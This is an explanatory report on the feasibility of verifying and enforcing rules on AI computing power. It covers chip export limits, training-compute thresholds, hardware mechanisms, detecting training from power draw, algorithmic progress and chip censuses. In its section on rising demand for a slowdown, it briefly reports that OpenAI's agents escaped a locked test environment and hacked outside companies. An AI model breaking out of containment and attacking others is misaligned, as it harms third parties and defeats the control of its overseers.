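# Feasibility Studies on Verifying and Enforcing Rules on AI Computing Power

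## Compute governance and what it asks of chips

Compute governance is the regulation of AI development through access to, and use of, the chips that supply its computing power, or "compute". These AI chips, also called accelerators, are data-centre processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Governments already regulate who may buy them. In October 2022, for example, the US Department of Commerce restricted their export to China. Many researchers also want to check what the chips do after they are sold, so that a government could tell whether a company or a rival state was following a rule on AI training. For several years this idea was mostly theoretical, but since 2025 researchers have started to measure whether it works.

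### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the usual argument for governing AI through compute. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it again at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. But while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out by disconnecting it. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed and memory. Large collections of chips are conspicuous. A data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably has more than 100 megawatts of power capacity, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 sites of that size existed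 in 2023.

Very few firms make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so a rule aimed at them would not affect the chips in phones, cars and home computers.

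Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in the argument. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants, and finding one does not reveal what its owner runs there. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Governing compute could also threaten privacy and give too much power to whoever controls the chips.

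The case is also much stronger for training than for inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that once a model exists, people can copy its parameters undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. Policing this would mean monitoring personal computers, which he rejects on ethical grounds. Most proposals therefore concentrate on large training runs.

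### How a training run uses chips

Training repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of examples through the network and compute its predictions, and a formula called the loss, *L*, scores how wrong these are. In the backward pass, they work back through the network to find how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. Then comes the parameter update, in which a routine called the optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

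θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the gradient and η for the size of the step. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a standard language model uses roughly two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and about twice that in the backward pass. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP. With one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that is about 10²⁶ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

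An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold, 10,000 chips would take over nine months, and 100,000 chips would take about a month. Frontier developers are those working at or near the limit of current capabilities. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what one such developer uses, and say that each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

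Developers divide the batch, and often the model itself, among all these chips, so the chips must exchange gradients and intermediate results over very fast links in every cycle. Inference needs far less traffic between chips, so a verifier can look for physical signs of training: heavy data flow, a regular alternation between computing and communicating, and a distinct burst of activity at the parameter update.

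Large training runs normally use a single large cluster, but this may not last. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Developers have little reason to accept the inconvenience while large runs are legal. Under a ban, Scher and Thiergart expect violators to train this way, so verifiers would have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

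### Prover, verifier and evidence

The terms for the two sides come from Shavit. The prover operates the chips and claims to comply with the rule, and the verifier checks that claim without trusting the prover. They could be a company and its national regulator, or two governments that have signed a treaty. Shavit's prover is a "covert adversary", meaning one that will break the rule if it benefits and can still appear compliant. A high enough chance of discovery will deter such a prover, even if violations remain possible.

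Verification establishes whether a prover is keeping the rule, while enforcement prevents, stops or penalises a breach. The two need different equipment. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes a mechanism for each. For verification, a protected area of the chip lets a user prove facts about a training run, such as the amount of computation, without exposing the data. For enforcement, the chip stops working without an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator must periodically renew. Both are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its server that report on, or restrict, how the chip is used.

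Evidence about a chip comes in several forms, which require different amounts of trust. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs. It is reliable only while the chip's key stays secret, since anyone who extracts the key can forge statements. Telemetry is the chip's own readings of things such as power, temperature and data traffic. It is cheap because data centres already collect it, but it passes through equipment that the prover controls. A side channel is a physical trace of the computation, such as the current drawn, that a verifier can measure from outside the chip with its own instrument. The prover cannot directly falsify that reading, though it can try to make forbidden work draw power like permitted work.

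All of this equipment sits in the prover's building, where the prover can open it up. Ideally, the hardware would resist any interference, but CNAS regards tamper-evident hardware as the more feasible next step. Such hardware may not prevent interference, but it keeps a trace that an inspector can find. That may be enough if inspectors can visit from time to time, but of little use otherwise.

### What a feasibility study does

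A feasibility study specifies a rule, an adversary and an acceptable error, then shows by measurement or argument whether a verifier can check compliance within that error despite the adversary. It is narrower than a policy proposal, which argues that a rule would be desirable and names a mechanism that might support it.

Whether a device is secure enough depends on the adversary. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and notes that makers of commercial security features did not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A feature that works well against a careless cloud customer may therefore fail against an intelligence service.

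A check's detection rate is the share of violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it wrongly flags. Designers can usually improve one by letting the other get worse. Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 chips once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will wrongly flag about 100 chips every day, and if investigating each one means a site visit or a look at confidential code, the scheme will become unworkable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its detection rules on five loads that involved no training, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular pulses, and the rules classified all five as training.

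### From frameworks to measurements

Shavit's March 2023 paper is the usual starting point for this literature. He modeled his framework on nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency has to establish whether centrifuges are making reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors would compare records saved on a sample of chips with the developer's account of its training, while governments tracked chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Shavit specifies the rule to be enforced and the adversaries, who include state hackers, but he sets no acceptable error rate beyond asking for detection "with high probability", and he leaves the engineering as a list of open problems. He also concedes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, which limits any such system to reliably detecting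 training runs above a certain size.

The 2024 reports grew largely out of export controls. In October 2023, the Commerce Department had asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from its restrictions. CNAS published its report in January 2024 and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the security adequate. Ten days later, RAND, an American research institute, published a working paper on two mechanisms for limiting the uses of US-designed chips. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper analyzes threats to such mechanisms and possible protections. By December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) was recommending that policymakers start with measures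 that firms could implement immediately, above all checking which country a chip is in.

Later surveys covered treaties as well as exports. In a report dated November 2024 that circulated more widely in 2025, Scher and Thiergart reviewed ways the United States and China might check each other. They thought verification was probably feasible given strong political will, partly because physical inspection can substitute for missing technology, but that the vast majority of methods first needed years of research. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers and ended with a list of open questions. Another 2025 survey sorted the available methods into six layers.

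These works rest mostly on expert judgement, which was pessimistic on some points. Scher and Thiergart thought it "likely difficult" to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power consumption when a state was trying to deceive the verifier. Several researchers tested this in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, alongside 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a single H200 from outside and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to the classifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checked the work that an operator had declared against the current its chip drew.

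Numbers like Gargiulo's improve on expert opinion, but they do not yet show that a treaty is feasible. An accuracy figure combines missed violations with false alarms, and judging a treaty requires the rate of each. A result from one chip in a laboratory also may not hold for 100,000 chips in a data centre whose owner has months to prepare a disguise.

### Why demand rose in 2026

While this work was under way, AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging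 Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, meaning AI research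 carried out by AI systems.

The letter asks for less than some headlines suggested. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it calls only for the ability to slow down if the need arises, not for a pause, and its signatories disagree about much else. They argue that competition pressures every company and every country not to slow down alone. Shavit described the same problem in 2023, noting that rivals who would all prefer more caution may have no way to verify that the others are being equally careful. Verification through chips is one possible solution, and in October 2026 a Berkeley-led group published a study of a much more drastic use of it, a ten-year pause on training enforced through chip design.

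## Setting the rule and the size of violation to catch

A verifier checking a limit on chip exports has to know where chips are and who owns them, while one checking a ban on AI training has to know what the chips are doing. Researchers therefore have to specify the rule before they can say who might break it, how soon the verifier must find out, and how many chips a violation would take.

### Four rules compared

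Export limits are the least demanding rules to verify. A violation is a chip in the wrong country or with the wrong owner, so sales records and location checks can be enough to detect it, without inspecting the owner's code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) groups these limits with production quotas, which restrict how many chips reach the market. Neither measure restricts what a lawful owner does with its chips.

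Reporting rules apply to individual training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares the main examples. Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train above 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. These thresholds already matter, since the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The regulator relies mostly on developers' own figures, but it also needs a way to discover unreported runs.

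A cap prohibits training runs above a certain size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The cap is strict enough that it would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To check compliance, a verifier must find almost all chips, separate training from inference, and add up FLOP over months and possibly across several sites.

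Under a ban on new training, the verifier does not need to add up how much computing power was used, because any training is a violation. But it must still watch almost every chip, and with so many chips, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Adjusting a small model on one graphics card would also technically break the ban, so its designers still have to choose a size below which nobody will check.

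| Rule | Violation | What the verifier must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Export limit | A chip in a forbidden country or with a forbidden owner | Location and ownership of chips |
| Reporting of large runs | An unreported or misreported run above the threshold | Total FLOP of each large run, and large clusters that nobody has declared |
| Cap on training compute | A run above the cap, at one site or several | Location of nearly all chips, whether they are training, and FLOP added up over time |
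| Ban on new training | Any training | Location of nearly all chips, and whether they are training |

A threshold can apply to a cluster instead of a run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOP per second as one possible limit, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. An inspector can check such a limit by counting chips on a single visit, whereas checking a run's total FLOP requires records of the whole run. Memory speed and the bandwidth between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but Al Ramiah and colleagues consider them too complex and variable to be the main trigger.

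### Who might break the rule

A firm is the easiest adversary to check because it has known premises, staff who may report it, and money that a court can take. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes established AI developers as highly competent but generally law-abiding. Such a firm seems more likely to arrange its work to stay below a threshold than to build a secret data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up payments.

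Smuggled chips never appear in the records, so a smuggler does not have to deceive the monitors of a declared data centre. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that financial investigators and supply-chain auditors may be unable to detect these chips. He points out that the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If one large training run needs 100,000 chips, then 100,000 missing chips are dangerous even if the verifier is monitoring millions of others.

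A state can do all of this, and it also controls the building. It can open the chips, order its staff to keep quiet and keep inspectors out of military sites. Barnett thinks states might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. Scher considers a secret national project that the verifier does not suspect exists. He also includes rogue academics, who have fewer resources and would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

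Export limits mostly have to withstand evasion by smugglers, and reporting rules mostly have to withstand evasion by firms. A cap or ban agreed between rival powers has to withstand evasion by states, so evidence that would satisfy a domestic regulator may do little to convince a foreign government.

### How soon the verifier must find out

Under a cap or a ban, the verifier should ideally discover a violation before the training run ends, because deleting a finished model may not remove every copy. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Late discovery may justify a punishment, but the developer could still have a copy, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

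Rival states face a second deadline, because the leader has to detect a violation and respond before the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, so an annual inspection could come too late. Gan also assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which would let the follower catch up faster if it started later. If it started in month 24, it would need only 5.74 months.

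A shorter deadline requires more monitoring, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile when the deadline falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Closely matched rivals have even less time, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

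These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes what each country would gain or lose. The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, a check that was fast enough at the start of a pause may be too slow two years later.

### How many chips a violation takes

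A developer can use more chips for less time, or fewer chips for longer. A convenient unit is therefore the chip-day, meaning one chip working for one day. If a run needs *C* FLOP and each chip delivers *r* FLOP per second in practice, then

chip-days = *C* ÷ (86,400 × *r*)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, this gives

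5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

or 100,000 chips for 145 days.

Every input here is an assumption:

- **Size of the run:** 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a round number for a frontier-scale run, not a measurement of a particular model.
- **Speed:** 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. Rahman lists the H100 as twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which would halve the total if the developer still achieved 40%.
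- **Type of chip:** By the same hardware figures, about 44,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s could do the work of 100,000 H100s. This is why researchers count in "H100-equivalents".
- **Reliability:** All the chips work on this run without interruption.

The length of the run is also an assumption. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about four years. At present that would be pointless, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months under current conditions, but about two years under an agreement that slowed the whole field. Over two years, 20,000 chips would be enough. A successful pause therefore reduces the number of chips a violator needs at once, although it also gives the verifier longer to catch the violator.

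The same formula helps explain the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. They would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, so a cluster of 16 would need almost five years to complete it. The same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where their monitoring begins, in 18 days.

### Why the number shrinks

If better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a violation that once took *N* chips takes *N* ÷ *g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. At 3x a year, the number of chips needed in the example above falls 27-fold in three years, from 100,000 to about 3,700. At 6x a year, it falls 216-fold, to about 460. Both figures assume the same type of chip and the same 145 days.

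Researchers disagree widely about *g*. The 3x estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others and covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

The estimate of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, and assumed that it depends on training compute *F* as follows:

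capability = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual saving in compute is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. But this result is very sensitive to *k*, and the three families together gave a range of 1x to 50x.

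MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16x to 60x a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pre-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. One reader commenting on the paper on the LessWrong forum thought that 16x to 26x was a reasonable estimate, if perhaps slightly high, of the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but that it overstated progress in algorithms.

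| Annual gain | Estimate | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2024 paper | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 16x | MIRI, low end | 6,300 | 390 | 24 |
| 60x | MIRI, high end | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 |

The figures at the bottom right of the table are hard to believe, and they extrapolate beyond MIRI's data. Even so, the spread is a serious problem for anyone designing a treaty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews published estimates from 1.1x to 300x a year. The essay's guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2x and 50x, and it describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". The training compute of many models is unknown, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some developers tune their models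 to the tests.

There is also some evidence that small violators would benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the architecture of modern language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a secret project with a few hundred chips cannot assume it will achieve the gains that large laboratories report. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³.

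Better data may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI gives an example in which researchers trained a smaller model to imitate BERT, an early language model, and kept 97% of its capability using 3% of the compute. A violator could use such methods to reproduce what a stronger model already does, but they are less obviously useful for going beyond it.

Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. The EU allows the European Commission to change its FLOP threshold without a full parliamentary vote, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. However, a lower threshold helps only if inspectors can find the smaller clusters it covers. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to about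 two years of average progress, and warn that a similar discovery might come with little notice.

### Training spread over distant sites

As Scher and Thiergart warned, a violator might also divide its chips among many buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the hardware. Newer algorithms make both easier because the sites exchange data less often. Spreading a run across sites makes it harder to notice, and harder to shut down because there is no single site to disconnect.

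Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated such runs and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only clusters too small for the proposed monitoring rules to cover. His simulation extrapolates far beyond the largest published run that used this family of methods, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the run in the example above. He also found that separate sites use compute less efficiently, so the developer would need to acquire more chips in total. He therefore recommends a registry of chips, a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters, and rewards for whistleblowers.

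Dispersal affects some checks more than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it weakens inspections for hidden clusters, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work if the clusters were fairly small. Verification that focuses on AI chips would fail if thousands of consumer devices could do the same work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Milton Mueller's view the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling all such computing. The same survey warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

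### Progress without large training runs

Compute thresholds also miss research that never involves a large run. Scher cites Barnett's earlier study of the algorithmic innovations in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced around half of these innovations with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

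The other half needed more. A small experiment also does not prove that an idea will work at scale, and Scher reports that practitioners often see promising ideas fail in larger tests. A secret group could therefore find many candidate ideas with small experiments, but would have to risk exposure by running larger ones to learn which ideas work at scale.

Developers can also make some models more capable during inference, without further training, by letting them run longer on each problem. Barnett notes that if this takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only in large clusters that inspectors already monitor. He is more concerned about models that can carry out AI research, because they could improve algorithms through inference alone, which a ban on training would not stop.

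### *The Closing Window*

Barnett's August 2026 paper brings these problems together. He asks whether governments that do not want to restrain AI today could still do so later. He starts from the cap proposed by his colleagues at MIRI and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable. These developments fall into four groups: losing track of hardware, erosion of the training threshold, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles.

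He then judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Four are reversible, including a state's refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI (including inference scaling), the development of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of an autonomous model. The political obstacles are generally easier to reverse than the technical ones, because governments can change their policies but can't remove technical knowledge that researchers already have.

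The developments also reinforce one another. For example, untracked chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because each chip can do more. Barnett believes nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends that governments act early by tracking existing chips, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and funding research on monitoring. He expects these measures to cost relatively little today.

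The paper lists risks carefully but does not measure how fast the window is closing. Barnett gives no probabilities or dates, and he cites a range for algorithmic progress, 3x to 60x a year, so wide that the problem could be gradual or immediate. The top of that range comes from his own institute. His recommendations are easier to defend than his sense of urgency, because a chip registry would be useful at either rate.

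### Could governments restrict research?

If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a violation, a long-lasting cap may also need limits on AI research. Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could verify such limits, but doesn't decide which research they should forbid. He lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking declared chips, and three for stopping the spread of algorithms and capable models. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense.

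Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for a verifier to interview. He also expects that outlawing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already provides a working model for whistleblowing. It pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

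One of Scher's proposals is for inspectors to review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were not known before the agreement. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would need a large cluster to make full use of it, and it could not use the declared ones without revealing the algorithm. The inspections would not stop a group with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Such data centres become more dangerous if AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts.

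Limits on research would also be more intrusive than limits on chips. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, review before publication, polygraphs and sting operations, and he warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is unsure whether verification would be easy enough. He shows that many tools exist, some with long records in other fields, but does not test how many secret projects they would catch.

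### Why frontier-scale cheating stays conspicuous

Most of these problems concern small violations, or violations some years into an agreement. Surpassing today's best models still takes a very large amount of hardware. Rahman, despite his conclusions about distributed training, accepts that a single frontier-scale data centre uses too much power and land to hide. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so anyone trying to keep up with the frontier needs more chips each year.

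Developers who spread training across many sites would still need this hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would average more than 800 megawatts, over twice the 350 megawatts that the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had when Epoch AI wrote.

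This protection is strongest at the start of a pause. While AI companies are racing, a violator has to match models that keep improving. During a pause, the best models stay the same, and if research keeps cutting the number of chips needed sixfold each year, 460 chips could reproduce after three years what takes 100,000 today. A one-year pause could therefore rely largely on finding big clusters, but a ten-year pause would need either effective limits on research or a way to find and check very small clusters.

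## Counting the chips and finding hidden ones

A verifier can check only the chips it knows about, so any scheme for checking what chips do depends on a census.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime. They split the task into three sub-problems: preventing escape from the regime (stopping violations inside monitored facilities), preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition (making sure new chips go only to monitored facilities), and detecting hidden capacity (finding existing chips that nobody has declared). The census covers acquisition and hidden capacity, while checks on chip use cover escape.

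For each policy, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which the policy stops working. They conclude that detection fails first as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips at any threshold, but a small hidden site looks much like any other building.

They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that detection gets less attention than preventing escape. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and eight for detection. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six use satellites. Only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading. Two others, plans by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues (which Koopmanschap co-wrote), list no measures for finding hidden facilities.

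### Declaring existing chips

When an agreement takes effect, each party would declare its chips and where it keeps them. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version of this step that could start immediately. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and colleagues would also require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt this idea, partly because it lets an operator cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

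The owners of most AI compute are easy to identify. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Checking that the declarations are complete is harder, because the verifier needs an independent estimate of how many chips exist and who bought them.

Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*, estimates who owns the world's AI chips without access to any company's private records. According to the database's *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates total sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue and average chip prices. It then divides the sales among buyers using analysts' estimates and Nvidia's disclosures, which attribute about half of its data-centre revenue to its largest customers, and checks some of the results against the buyers' capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this work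 traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's figures as numbers of chips, but the figures are in H100-equivalents. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Inspectors count physical chips, so a declaration has to state the model of each chip before anyone can compare the declaration with such an estimate.

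The estimate also has gaps. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be installed until weeks or months later. The estimate leaves out unsold stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which supplies the totals, covers five chip designers and begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers found that they had overcounted chips under "Other" owners by about one million H100-equivalents. That was 5% of the world total, enough to fill ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Governments could get a much better estimate by requiring manufacturers to hand over their order records.

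### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments would by default refuse transfers outside the regime, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

Tracking chips is plausible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates both chip manufacturing and advanced packaging. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at these companies.

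Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as the threshold falls, because following one chip is no harder when a violation takes fewer of them. They accept that stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier, but see no particular cluster size at which tracking would fail. Secret factories are a more distant problem because nobody can currently build one capable of making frontier AI chips. Even if simpler chips became sufficient, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would have to look for at the same threshold.

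Chinese production complicates this because chips made in China don't have to cross a border. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Even that would be a lot of chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

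### Searching for undeclared facilities

Epoch AI also maintains a database of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and its *Methodology* for the database gives 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% therefore reflected how much Epoch AI had searched more than how much could be found. The remaining half is not necessarily hidden either, since the researchers concentrate on the largest sites and warn that many below 100 megawatts are missing.

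The coverage is uneven, however. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data. The method works best where companies announce their plans and local governments publish permits.

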